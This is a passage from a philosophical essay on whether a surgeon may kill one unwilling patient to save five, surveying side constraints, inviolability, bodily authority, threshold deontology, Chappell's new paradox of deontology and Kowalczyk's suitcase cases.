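A reviewer of Kerstein's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that Kantians can avoid this by interpreting respect so that it is compatible with killing in self-defence, which lets them keep a fundamental principle without exceptions. That may work for muggers, who are attacking someone, but it is harder to see how it would work for an innocent person whose death would save a million. Kerstein's position is more believable in that case, but it makes the ban harder to defend in the surgeon's case, because someone who admits that a million lives can outweigh the ban has to explain why five cannot.

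### Whether counting someone is respecting him

Utilitarians deny that they violate the ban. Chappell (2023), in *The Mere Means Objection*, points out that a utilitarian surgeon would give up things she values, including her own interests, to spare the young man, and nobody makes sacrifices for a mere tool. She gives his life the same weight as anyone else's. Utilitarians clearly value people differently from the things they do value only as means, such as the natural environment. Chappell adds that losing out is different from counting for less. When friends draw straws for an unpleasant chore, the loser has a worse day than the others, but they have not treated him as less important.

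Chappell defends this reply against Frances Kamm with a case in which a rescuer has enough medicine to save either two children or one pharmacist, who would then make more in time to save three other children. Kamm argues that saving the pharmacist for this reason treats people merely as means, because the rescuer rejects the two children for not being useful. Chappell replaces the pharmacist with a machine that could copy the medicine in time for the three. Using the machine would treat nobody merely as a means, and saving three children and a pharmacist can hardly be worse than saving three children alone. The reply seems right, but the case differs importantly from the surgeon's, because the rescuer takes nothing from the two children, while the surgeon takes the young man's organs.

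A Kantian can accept that the utilitarian values the young man but reply that counting his interests is different from respecting him. He refused the operation, and the utilitarian surgeon treats his refusal as information about how much he stands to lose. She adds that to the total, finds that the total favours operating, and never treats the decision as his. The friends' lottery is fair partly because they chose to hold it, whereas nobody asked the young man whether he wanted to enter one. A utilitarian would show the same sort of concern for a horse, giving its suffering full weight and sparing it where she could, even though a horse cannot refuse to take part in a plan.

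Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, offers a theoretical basis for this answer. He argues that humanity matters as a status, not as a value, because it makes someone a member of the group for whom other people's principles must be able to hold as universal laws. On that view, the young man's standing limits which principles the surgeon may act on. Assigning him a value in her calculation, however high, leaves out this limit.

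Chappell responds that Kantians are only restating their own theory. Both sides agree that persons are ends in themselves but disagree about what follows, so a utilitarian could equally accuse the Kantian of failing to value the five as ends. The charge has some force, since the five are pleading for their lives and the surgeon is letting them die. The Kantian can reply that a surgeon who refrains does not use the five for anything, and that their need gives them no authority over someone else's body. Robert Nozick relied on the same thought when he appealed to Kant to support side constraints. But Kant's derivation alone does not establish a person's authority over his own body. If the derivation works, it shows that persons matter unconditionally, which Chappell accepts. A Kantian still has to explain why someone who matters unconditionally may veto the use of his body when five others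 will die if he refuses.

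## Side constraints and the inviolability of persons

Many modern attempts to explain the young man's veto begin with Robert Nozick, who distinguished in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) between two places a prohibition can have in a moral theory. It can be part of the goal, as in the utilitarianism of rights, or it can be a side constraint. In the second structure, an agent chooses, among the acts that don't violate constraints C, the one that best achieves goal G. If G is saving lives and C forbids operating on people who refuse, the surgeon must rule out the operation before she compares results. Nozick remarked that if Kant had thought of his formula as a goal, he would have told people to "minimize the use of humanity simply as a means". Someone following that instruction might have to use one person to stop others from using several.

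This describes a constraint without justifying it. Nozick's justification starts from ordinary prudence. People go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and they do unpleasant work for its results. Nozick argued that this reasoning does not justify making some members of a society suffer losses so that others gain more, because there are only individual people, and no social entity whose gain makes up for the loss. The dental patient keeps his own teeth, whereas the young man gets nothing from the five transplants, and "his is the only life he has". Nozick concluded that nobody may force the sacrifice on him.

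### The separateness of persons

John Rawls had made a similar charge in *A Theory of Justice* (1971): "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He thought utilitarians take the way one person sensibly balances gains and losses over a lifetime and apply it to a whole society, as though everyone in it were a single person. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that many arguments for utilitarianism do not take this form. Hare, for instance, started from equal concern for everyone, which does not require believing that they are a single person.

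The charge might instead be that the young man, unlike the dentist's patient, gets no benefit to compensate him. Chappell and Meissner answer that compensation is essential only if people have no reason to make sacrifices for anyone else's sake, which few moral theories hold. Each of the five also has only one life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts imposing a burden on one person to benefit another. David Brink points out that Rawls's own principles often require uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. The tax example is weaker against Nozick, who held that forcing people to contribute to others' welfare violates their rights. But most people who think the surgeon may not operate also think that the state may tax her salary. They therefore cannot base the young man's veto on his lack of compensation,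 and need some reason to treat organs differently from income.

Another version of the charge is that utilitarians see people as interchangeable containers of welfare. Chappell (2015), in *Value Receptacles*, imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. She sees that total welfare will be the same either way, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie makes a deep moral mistake, but attributes it to her belief that only total welfare has value in itself. A utilitarian can instead believe that each person's welfare is a separate good, and she will then feel torn between the victims. Similarly, an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others regrets the one she destroyed, whereas someone who invests five dollars to earn ten has nothing to regret.

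Chappell's reply rebuts the charge that utilitarians must regard people as replaceable, but the surgeon still operates, now with regret. The comparison with paintings also leaves out what matters most to a deontologist, which is that a person, unlike a painting, has a say in whether they are used to save others.

Noggle (2000), in *On the Cross of Mere Utility*, questions how utilitarians relate a person's value to the value of her welfare. He compares a person to Independence Hall, where delegates signed the Declaration of Independence. The building is worth more than the sum of its bricks, so a larger pile of bricks could not make up for demolishing it. If a person is similarly worth more than the sum of the good things in her life, others may not sacrifice her merely to add welfare to their own lives. This argument would protect the young man against any number of people who would enjoy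 some benefit from his death, but it does not clearly protect him against the five, because Noggle thinks people may sometimes sacrifice one person to save many lives.

The charge might also concern adding up benefits and harms across people. Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, divides it into the claim that such sums cannot make one outcome better than another and the claim that they cannot determine what people ought to do. He finds the first untenable. John Taurek had gone even further, arguing that there is no moral reason to prefer one death to five, or even to five million. If Taurek is right, the surgeon has no case for operating, but a lifeguard who can reach either five swimmers or one also has no reason to choose the five.

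A more moderate view rejects only the adding up of small benefits. On this view, for example, we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. Derek Parfit imagined applying this principle in turn to each member of a community of just over a million people. Everyone gains a year, but choosing the minutes every time would have given each person one minute on each of the other million or so turns, about two years in total. The principle therefore leaves everybody worse off. Even if it were sound, it would not help the young man, because each of the five stands to lose as much as he does.

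The separateness of persons does not seem to explain the constraint on its own. In one of Philippa Foot's cases, rescuers can save either five people from drowning or one person drowning elsewhere, and they should go to the five. In another, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road, and most people think they may not. The lone swimmer and the man on the road are equally separate persons with one life each, and neither gets anything in return for his death. Norcross argues that the objection to adding up gains and losses across people when deciding what to do relies on distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die, whose moral importance almost all consequentialists deny.

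He is right that the separateness of persons does not establish those distinctions, but the charge still raises a question about authority. Chappell and Meissner deny that anyone could reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off against his interests. They are surely right, since the lone swimmer has no veto over where the rescuers go. But the man on the road and the young man claim a veto only over what others do to their bodies, and this narrower claim may have a better defence.

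### Inviolability as a status

Nozick knew his argument was unfinished. He asked which characteristic of persons makes constraints appropriate, and thought that neither intelligence, free will nor moral agency would explain it alone. He conjectured that the answer lies in a person's capacity to shape his life according to an overall plan and so give it meaning. But he then asked why people should not maximise the total meaningfulness in the world, and left that question for another occasion. Even *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2004), which defends his side constraints, concedes that Nozick's book contains little sustained justification for the rights it starts from.

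Frances Kamm, in *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status* (1992) and later work, bases constraints on what morality permits people to do to one another. Suppose that murderers have poisoned the five patients. If the surgeon may kill the young man to save them, she would also have been permitted to kill any of the five for the same reason, so all six are people whom others may use in this way. If she may not, the five die, but killing them was wrong and would have been wrong even if it had served a greater good. Kamm calls this status inviolability. The murderers ignore it but cannot take it away, just as a thief does not abolish property rights by stealing. People would lose it if morality permitted the surgeon to kill the young man, even if she never did so.

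Nagel (1995), in *Personal Rights and Public Space*, similarly treats rights as making every member of the moral community inviolable. He thought that if it were permissible to harm people in certain ways, this would itself be an evil, in addition to the harm. On both accounts, a surgeon who refuses to kill one person to prevent five murders does not neglect inviolability, because how inviolable people are does not depend on how many murders take place.

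Kamm thinks that numbers matter. In her interview with Alex Voorhoeve, *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality* (2009), she rejected his suggestion that rights, like friendship, might call for respect rather than promotion. She thinks that rescuers who can protect either one person or five others from the same attack, without mistreating anyone, should protect the five.

The status argument can look like wishful thinking, because even if it might be better for everyone to be inviolable, it does not follow that anyone is. Nagel admitted that it is curious to infer that people have rights from how much worse things would be if they had none. Kamm avoids the inference by denying that people can give themselves a moral status. Voorhoeve asked her why people shouldn't make themselves still more inviolable by forbidding anyone to divert the trolley from five people onto one. She answered that,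 given what persons are, they either have a status or they don't. She therefore needs an account of what persons are, which she told Voorhoeve she had not yet articulated, though she suspected that it has something to do with being rational.

### The rival status of being unignorable

Shelly Kagan, a defender of consequentialism, accepts that inviolability might be one mark of a person's importance, but he thinks "saveability" is another. The more inviolable people are, the less saveable they are, because there are fewer ways in which anyone may rescue them. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes a parallel objection using the term *unignorability*. People are more unignorable when there are fewer circumstances in which others may stand by while they come to harm. All six people are more inviolable if the surgeon may not operate, and more unignorable if she must. Either rule treats them as equals,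 and one of the five might well prefer to be the kind of being whom nobody may leave to die.

Kamm replied to Voorhoeve that status belongs to individuals. To find out how much a drowning man matters, we should ask how great a loss, short of death, we would impose on someone else to save him alone. The number of people we would kill to save a thousand depends partly on the size of the group, just as someone might sacrifice a valuable jug to save enough knick-knacks without thinking any single one valuable. Voorhoeve objected that we might still learn something about the value of each from the number it takes, and that a person seems more inviolable if others may kill him only to save more than twenty people than if they may do so to save two. Kamm answered that this was not straightforward either, because perhaps we should compare people's losses one pair at a time.

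Her reply shows that none of the five becomes individually more important because the surgeon may kill someone to save them all. But she cannot easily use it against saveability without also weakening the case for inviolability. If the size of a group shows nothing about the worth of its members, it is hard to see why refusing to kill one person to save five should show more about his worth than refusing to kill him to save one. Counting marks of importance therefore seems unlikely to settle the dispute.

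We can ask instead which status suits a person better. A person who is unignorable in the relevant sense has a claim on other people's organs. Since everyone would have this claim, everyone's organs would be available to others. A person who prefers this arrangement is not confused, and MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell would point out that it improves each person's chances of survival. Whether others may impose it on someone who refuses depends on who has authority over his body.

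### Authority over one's own body

Warren Quinn gave the most direct answer in "Actions, Intentions, and Consequences: The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing" (1989). He argued that a person's body and mind are parts of *him*, so it is fitting for him to have the main say over what others may do to them. Denying him that say would be a "grave indignity", even if it promoted welfare. He added that something is really a person's own only if his say over it can prevail against the greater needs of others. If the surgeon has to ask the young man for his organs but may take them whenever more lives depend on it, the young man has the use of them only until somebody needs them more.

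Quinn's argument explains several things that the separateness of persons does not. The surgeon's salary is not part of her, so a government can tax it without disposing of her. The rescuers take nothing from the lone swimmer when they go elsewhere and he dies, but they would have to override the trapped man's say over his own body. The five patients' need for organs gives them no say over the young man's body, and the surgeon who lets them die does not override their say over their own bodies.

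A utilitarian can reply that the young man's say might carry great weight without being decisive. She can also ask why his organs being part of him should settle who may use them, given that the five will otherwise lose their whole bodies. Quinn's answer depends on the claim that personal authority is *fitting* for beings with ends of their own. This is more informative than an appeal to status alone, because it identifies what the status protects, but it will not convince someone who does not find the arrangement fitting.

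Michael Otsuka objects that a person with true sovereignty over his body would also have authority to enforce it. This might allow people under attack to defend themselves at the expense of innocent bystanders, and sovereignty would then support the five as much as the young man. *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (2015) defends the inviolability approach against this kind of criticism. The best reply seems to be that people may use force against their attackers but not against third parties, just as a country's right to defend its borders does not include a right to conscript the citizens of a neutral neighbour.

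### Standing to make claims

Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), explains what kind of reason a refusal gives. Suppose a man is standing on a woman's sore foot. She might point out that her pain is bad, which gives anyone who can relieve it a reason to do so. Or she might demand that he move, which relies on her authority to make demands of him and his accountability to her. Darwall notes that these two reasons can conflict. If keeping his foot there would shock two other people into getting off other people's feet, the badness of pain would favour leaving it there, but her demand would still be a reason to move, because it is a claim against him about her foot.

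For Darwall, dignity is this standing to make claims on others and hold them accountable. On his view, the young man who refuses is exercising an authority that the surgeon also has and relies on whenever she objects to what someone does to her.

But the five patients have the same standing and also make demands. Darwall needs to explain why they may demand that nobody poison them but may not demand the young man's heart. He turns to contractualism, holding that valid demands are those that free and equal persons could reasonably accept from one another. A utilitarian could reply that such persons would accept a rule of sacrificing one to save five. Quinn's claim about the body gives them a reason to refuse that rule, so the two accounts are stronger together than either alone.

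### How strong the constraints are

The argument so far leaves open whether the surgeon may operate once enough lives are at stake. Nozick asked whether people may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but said in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, thinks the question matters a great deal. He accuses Nozick of sliding from the widely accepted view that rights limit the pursuit of good outcomes "to some extent" to the view that they do so "entirely", which Nozick's political conclusions require.

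Courts have sometimes treated dignity as absolute. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects, even though they would probably have died in the crash anyway.

Many deontologists cannot believe that it is always wrong to kill one person to save a million. They adopt threshold deontology, the view that constraints hold until the harm of respecting them becomes great enough. If the surgeon can save *n* people by killing the young man, a utilitarian permits the operation in principle whenever *n* is greater than 1. An absolutist forbids it for every *n*, while a threshold deontologist permits it only when *n* reaches some much larger number, *T*.

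The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argues in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000) that any such threshold is arbitrary. Suppose that the threshold *T* is 1,000 and that 999 people will drown unless someone kills an innocent man. Nobody may kill him. If one more person wanders into danger, it becomes permissible to kill the innocent man to save them all. It seems strange that the 999 may be saved this way only because another person is also in danger.

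A threshold deontologist can reply that the reason against killing is as strong as the reason to save about a thousand people. At 999 the two reasons are nearly balanced, so it is not surprising that one more life changes the verdict. It also doesn't matter much if the boundary is vague, since people make sensible decisions about risk and punishment without exact boundaries. But this explains only what a threshold is like, not why the constraint should weigh as much as a thousand lives rather than fifty or a million.

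A rule utilitarian could use welfare to set the threshold, calculating how many lives an exception would have to save to make up for mistakes and lost trust, as in the formula for overriding consent. If a deontologist took her threshold from that calculation, the strength of her constraint would depend on welfare, which she set out to deny.

Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990) offers a way to avoid choosing a threshold number. She allows that people may sometimes infringe a right to produce enough good, but they may not reach that amount by adding up goods across people: "where claims are concerned, the numbers do not count". One way to apply this is to compare the right-holder's loss with what each other person would lose. A rescuer may then shove a bystander aside to save a drowning child, because a bruise is trivial compared with a death, but she may not kill him to save a million children,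 because no single child would lose more than he would. The test gives a principled limit, but for killing it leads back to the absolute view that thresholds were meant to avoid.

Noggle thinks this is too strict. His example is Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who comes upon a captain about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Noggle thinks Jim may do it. Many people agree, but the case is weak evidence for a threshold of nineteen lives, since the man Jim shoots would have died anyway, whereas the young man would have gone home after his check-up.

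A deontologist who accepts a threshold concedes something to the utilitarian, because she accepts that saving enough lives can justify mistreating someone. This does not commit her to the impartial theory that counts a killing as worse than many deaths from disease. Under that theory, a surgeon should still kill one person to prevent two murders. The threshold deontologist would refuse, because two lives are far below her threshold.

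The concession is more awkward for someone who bases constraints on dignity. Nozick imagined borrowing a tool on condition that it not be used in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a specified amount. He thought it would still be a tool, though not completely the borrower's own. A person whom others may kill to save a thousand lives seems to be in a similar position. A defender can use Kamm's account to answer that inviolability comes in degrees, and that such a person has a far higher status than one whom others may kill for a net gain of one life. The defender can also keep Kant's contrast between dignity and price by counting only lives, or losses nearly as grave, towards the threshold. No amount of money or comfort would then justify killing the young man, though saving enough other people might.

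## Whether one violation is justified to prevent five

Under a utilitarianism of rights, the surgeon should kill one person to save five patients whom murderers have poisoned. Defenders of constraints reject this conclusion, but someone who values dignity because such wrongs are terrible seems to have good reason to want fewer of them.

In 1974, Nozick asked whether it is irrational to accept a side constraint instead of a rule requiring people to minimise violations of it. Samuel Scheffler sharpened the question in the 1980s. According to *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* (Lippert-Rasmussen 1999), Scheffler asked how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act that would minimise the total number of comparably objectionable acts and have no other morally relevant effect. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013) describes a smaller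 case, in which one person violates another and thereby prevents two similar violations, but intuitively still acts wrongly.

A utilitarian who says that five lives outweigh one appeals to a good that a deontologist can rank below dignity. Scheffler's question is harder to dismiss because it relies only on the deontologist's own belief that killing the young man would be a grave wrong.

### Whether a constraint is a goal

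Many deontologists reply that the question ignores Nozick's distinction between constraints and goals. Lippert-Rasmussen supports this by pointing out that constraints forbid people to harm one innocent person now even to stop *themselves* from harming more people later. A goal of harming few people would recommend harming the one. He concludes that constraints do not conflict with maximising rationality, because accepting them does not commit anyone to a view about which states of affairs are valuable.

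Sophie Grace Chappell (not Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends utilitarianism) gives a more general version of this reply in *Intuition, System, and the "paradox" of deontology*. She argues that the paradox arises if the role of agency is to bring about goodness, which a non-consequentialist can deny. Some reasons come from the past or the present. If I promised yesterday to meet someone, I have a reason to go today even if my going produces nothing of value. Similarly, the young man's refusal might give the surgeon a reason not to operate that is not a reason to bring about any outcome.

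This reply answers the charge of irrationality, since nobody is irrational for not pursuing a goal she does not have. But a decent surgeon wants the five to escape their murderers, whether or not a constraint gives her that aim. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, argues that earlier solutions failed because they did not distinguish a puzzle about rationality from one about value. Even if it is rational to obey the constraint, the deontologist still has to explain why obeying it matters more than saving five people from being murdered.

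### What onlookers should want

The usual explanation is that the constraint makes each person specially responsible for what she does herself. Dougherty calls this the Textbook View, which holds that deontologists differ from consequentialists by accepting agent-relative constraints. The view has difficulty explaining the case of the surgeon who poisoned the five patients herself, and more difficulty explaining cases of people who merely watch.

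In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Richard Yetter Chappell imagines Ard, an agent-relative deontologist, who sees someone about to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five people. Ard wants the five to live, so he shouts encouragement. When the would-be pusher tells Ard to do it himself, he answers that it would be wrong. The pusher objects that it would be just as wrong for either of them, and Ard agrees but says the pusher's wrongdoing is not his concern. Ard's position is consistent, but he seems to care more about avoiding wrongdoing himself than about the man who would be pushed.

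The question also affects what bystanders should do. Segev, in *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, supposes that a bystander could offer the would-be killer a drink that sends him to sleep. Similarly, a nurse might put a sedative in the surgeon's coffee. Most people would want the nurse to do it. But constraints on doing harm, intending harm and using people give her no reason to, because she can stand aside without doing any of these things. Most deontologists also think people should promote good outcomes when no constraint forbids it and they lose nothing by it. They therefore seem committed to saying that the nurse would be wrong to stop the surgeon, since the five would then die. Segev notes that if nobody had a reason to prevent such wrongs, a state could punish the surgeon because she deserved it but not to deter other surgeons.

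One reader of Chappell's post suggested that there might also be a constraint against *letting* someone die as a means, which a nurse would break if she stood by so that the five could have the organs. Chappell accepted that a deontologist could say this, but observed that the nurse's attitude would still be odd. She would have to stop the surgeon while wishing she had been too far away to intervene, so that the killing could have gone ahead and saved the five.

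Kamm and Nagel avoid this problem by basing the constraint on the victim's inviolability. But the young man is the same person for the nurse as for the surgeon, which suggests that the nurse should also want the surgeon to refrain. Kieran Setiya accepts this in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018), writing that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, "you should not want others to do so either". Everyone should share this preference, so it is agent-neutral. Setiya concludes that even a consequentialist who gives everyone the same ranking of outcomes can accept constraints. Chappell's "Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology" (2017) calls the case against the usual agent-relative view convincing.

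In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore describes the ranking this requires for promises, which puts avoiding violations committed to prevent other violations ahead of having fewer violations overall. The paradox can return when such a ranking is applied to killing. Suppose five surgeons in other cities are each about to cut up a patient to prevent several murders, and our surgeon can stop all five by killing the young man. If the priority is to minimize killings committed to prevent other killings, she should kill him. To avoid this conclusion, Setiya would have to rank a killing that prevents *those* killings as even worse, and do the same at every further level. In *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, Cox and Hammerton (2021) also object that his proposal fails to capture some features of constraints. A deontologist can answer these objections by keeping Setiya's claim about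 what onlookers should want and giving up his attempt to fit it into consequentialism.

### Chappell's new paradox

Richard Yetter Chappell argues in "Preference and Prevention: A New Paradox of Deontology" (*Free & Equal*, 2025) that Setiya's claim is untenable even for a deontologist. He first asks how people should feel about a violation that would produce the best outcome. A *robust* deontologist thinks that, in general, everyone should prefer that the agent respect the constraint. A *quiet* deontologist thinks the constraint gives reasons only to the agent, so onlookers should join the utilitarian in hoping she breaks it. Chappell makes an exception for people with a strong personal stake, such as the parent of one of the five.

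The proof compares four outcomes. Chappell calls his agent Protagonist, but the surgeon will do, with five poisoners as the other killers.

- *Five Killings*: the surgeon does nothing, and the five patients die of the poison.
- *One Killing to Prevent Five*: she kills the young man, and his organs save the five.
- *Failed Prevention*: she kills him for the same reason, but the transplants fail and all six die.
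- *Six Killings*: she kills him for the fun of it, and the five die as well.

One outcome is *vastly* preferable to another, in Chappell's sense, if the preference for it should be stronger than the preference that one ordinary murder not happen. The proof then runs as follows, with an impartial onlooker doing the preferring:

1. The surgeon acts wrongly in One Killing to Prevent Five, because she breaks an important constraint, and she ought to bring about Five Killings instead. (Chappell assumes this in order to refute it.)
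2. If an agent can bring about only one of two outcomes, and an important constraint makes it wrong to choose the first but not the second, an onlooker may prefer the second.
3. So an onlooker may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. (From 1 and 2.)
4. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention.
5. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings.
6. So an onlooker may vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings. (From 3, 4 and 5.)
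7. But an onlooker may not vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings, because they differ by exactly one ordinary murder.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so one of the earlier lines must be false. The contradiction follows even though line 2 is weaker than Setiya's claim, since it allows onlookers to side with the young man but doesn't require them to.

If one ordinary murder counts as 1 unit of badness, Five Killings counts as 5 and Six Killings as 6. An onlooker who prefers Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five must rate the latter as worse than 5. By line 5, Failed Prevention is no worse than 6, so a failed operation is less than 1 unit worse than a successful one. An onlooker who sides with the young man beforehand must therefore care less about whether five more people are murdered than she would normally care about a single murder.

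Line 4 seems undeniable when one imagines the hospital an hour after the killing. The young man is dead, so the only thing left to settle is whether the five poisoned patients live, and there is no longer anyone whose interests compete with theirs. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), an earlier draft of the argument, says that failing to care greatly about whether they live would show them severe disrespect.

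### Which line to give up

A defender of dignity might reject line 5 and say that killing someone as a means is much worse than an ordinary murder. She would have to count the killing of the young man as worse than five murders to make the difference between success and failure as large as five murders. If she thinks the surgeon may not kill him even to prevent 999 murders, she must count it as worse than 999. She must also count it as worse than killing him for fun, since otherwise Six Killings would be just as bad as Failed Prevention. An onlooker who learned that all six had died should then hope that the surgeon had killed the young man for her own amusement and had never tried to help anyone, which seems clearly wrong.

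Setiya in effect rejects line 4. He accepts that even *two* ordinary murders are preferable to one killing that prevents five, and he explains this by how events unfold. If the only way to save someone is to wrongly kill an innocent person, he thinks the situation is already as bad as if the person who needs saving were going to die. In his words, "the damage has been done", and the surgeon who kills the young man only makes things worse. This is a natural thought while the surgeon is still deciding, because she has no permissible way to save the five. But Chappell replies that it also implies that little is gained when the five survive, which is hard to imagine telling them as they recover.

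Before the surgeon acts, it seems right to hope that she refrains, and once she has operated, it seems right to hope that the transplants succeed, but these hopes do not fit into a single ranking of outcomes. In a fifth possible outcome, the surgeon kills the young man, the transplants fail, and one of the poisoned patients recovers by luck. Five people die, as in Five Killings, and the surgeon's good intentions hardly make this outcome worse than five ordinary murders. Four fewer people die in One Killing to Prevent Five, so it is better than this outcome and ought to be better than Five Killings too, which the robust deontologist denies. The same comparison is a problem for someone who thinks onlookers should have no preference between Five Killings and One Killing to Prevent Five, unless she agrees with Taurek that the numbers don't count.

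She could keep both hopes by giving up transitivity, the principle that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. She would say that saving the five counts in favour of an outcome when the young man is dead either way, but not when saving them requires his death. This describes fairly well what a constraint does. But circular preferences cause trouble for people who have to make several choices in a row.

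A reader of Chappell's first version, *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), proposed separating two kinds of preference. A deontologist can prefer *that* fewer killings happen, while holding that nobody should prefer *to* kill an innocent person. On this view, how tragic an outcome is does not determine what anyone may do. Chappell answered that he was asking what a benevolent observer should want, and an observer isn't choosing what to do. If the deontologist says the observer should want fewer killings, she has rejected line 2 and become a quiet deontologist.

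Quiet deontology is consistent, but Chappell thinks it makes morality lamentable. It would require a perfectly informed surgeon to do something that an ideal spectator would wish she hadn't done. His later post *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* argues that either consequentialism is correct or morality is lamentable and people with beneficent motives should coordinate against it. On this view, quiet deontologists should be pleased when others become consequentialists. *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* describes a trolley case in which a robot pushes someone if a majority votes for it, and argues that quiet deontologists should abstain and let the consequentialists win.

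This practical conclusion seems too strong. A quiet deontologist who wants good outcomes has much the same reason as Hare's archangel to defend firm constraints in public and vote for them. Chappell accepts that this is coherent. But the quiet deontologist would then recommend constraints to others for their good effects while obeying them herself for a different reason.

It is not always strange to regret that someone did the right thing. One reader mentioned a bodyguard who must protect his client from a small harm when he could have protected a bystander from a much greater one. We might well wish he had been free to help the bystander. Chappell replied that the bodyguard has a special obligation, which everyone agrees is agent-relative, whereas the surgeon faces a constraint. The distinction is fair, but the example still shows that an action can be right even if we regret it.

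Darwall's account of dignity as standing to make claims offers the quiet deontologist a reason that doesn't depend on the surgeon's concern for her own moral purity. The young man's claim is against the surgeon, so she would wrong him by operating, and a nurse who hopes that she will operate does not wrong him in the same way. Even so, the position is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks of dignity as a status that everybody must respect. The nurse would have to tell the young man that he has every right to refuse and that she hopes the surgeon ignores him. Rejecting line 2 is probably still the least objectionable way to keep constraints, because rejecting line 4 or line 5 requires saying something false about the five victims or about the killer's motives.

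Chappell himself gives up line 1 but still endorses rights as part of a two-level theory like Hare's, in which firm rules would not bind infallible angels. A deontologist thinks the surgeon must leave the young man alone even if she is such an angel.

### People in suitcases

In all these cases everyone knows who would be sacrificed. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2023) considers what deontologists should say when nobody knows this. Three people, A, B and C, are each shut in a suitcase, and nobody knows who is in which one. One suitcase is on a footbridge and the other two are on the track below, in the path of a runaway trolley. Toppling the suitcase on the bridge would kill the person inside and save the other two.

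If nobody topples the suitcase, each of the three people has a two in three chance of dying. If someone does, the chance falls to one in three, so all three would want someone to push. The constraint against pushing therefore worsens everyone's prospects, including those of whoever is on the bridge. This goes beyond the usual utilitarian complaint that constraints lead to more deaths overall. A deontologist who says she refuses to push out of respect for persons has to explain whom she is respecting.

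Some deontologists accept the push because they hold that one may break a constraint when doing so is in everyone's interest *ex ante*, that is, given what people know beforehand. In *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger and critic of deontology, objects that they may learn more partway through. In the blogger's example, the suitcase is so heavy that pushing it takes an hour, and after half an hour the person pushing can see who is inside. Pushing is now bad for that particular person, so the deontologist has to stop. She has mildly traumatised the person on the bridge and helped nobody, and she could have predicted this at the start.

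She might try to plan around her later scruples. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, and here it means that she never starts pushing. But Kowalczyk describes a second case in which this policy makes things worse. Nobody knows who is where at 12:00, but everyone will by 13:00. The trolley arrives at 13:15. If she pulls a lever at 12:00 rather than at 13:00, the two survivors will endure an extra hour of screaming from the person on the track. Waiting is better for them and worse for nobody. But she knows that at 13:00 she will refuse to pull the lever on someone she can identify, so she has to pull it at 12:00 and cause an hour of pointless suffering.

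The alternative is resolute choice, which means making the best plan at the start and keeping to it. She would then wait until 13:00 and kill the person on the bridge, whom she can now see. On this view, what she may do depends on what she knew long ago. Suppose she foresaw in 1990 that she would face this choice in 2020. She should push now if she did not foresee who would be on the bridge, because pushing was in everyone's interest in 1990, but not if she did foresee it. It is hard to believe that the person's life depends on such a detail. The view also threatens the original constraint, since almost any killing to save more people might once have been a good bet for everyone involved.

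A defender who bases dignity on authority over one's own body can more naturally reply that we should ask the three people. If they all agree in advance, pushing overrides nobody's authority over their own body. But if each of them may withdraw, the person on the bridge will do so as soon as he sees that he is the one there, and the problem of half-completed plans returns. If they may not withdraw, the defender has to accept that a man's agreement an hour ago justifies killing him while he pleads with her to stop.

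It is also unclear how much she must know about a person before the constraint applies. Caspar Hare (not R. M. Hare) imagines a crack in the suitcase that reveals the occupant's ear. Seeing an ear hardly seems enough to make pushing wrong, but neither does seeing the outline of a head or learning a childhood nickname. It is difficult to believe that some particular amount of information turns a permissible act into murder.

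Other deontologists refuse to push even when nobody knows who is where. Caspar Hare also has a case against them. Beside the first track is a second, with its own trolley and footbridge, and sandbags in place of people. There are three buttons. Button *a* moves A to the matching position in the second setup and topples whatever is on the second footbridge. If A was on the first track, the toppled sandbag saves him, but if he was on the first footbridge, he is the one who falls. Pressing the button cuts his risk of death from two in three to one in three and leaves everyone else's unchanged. It seems plainly right to press it, much as it is right to give an unconscious patient the safer of two treatments. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C.

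Pressing all three buttons puts everyone on the second track, topples whoever is on the bridge and saves the other two, just as the push does. The refuser has to say that pressing each button is an improvement, but that pressing all three is worse than pressing none. Kowalczyk describes a choice in which this position leads to a bad result. Stopping a timer at 12:00 moves nobody, stopping it at 12:30 moves all three people, stopping it at 13:00 moves A and B, and stopping it at 13:30 moves only A. If nobody stops it, everyone stays put. Each earlier time from 13:30 back to 12:30 is better for one more person. But stopping it at 12:30 amounts to pushing, which the refuser rules out, so she has to stop it at 12:00. That has the same effect as never stopping it, except that in Kowalczyk's case it also traumatises the survivor.

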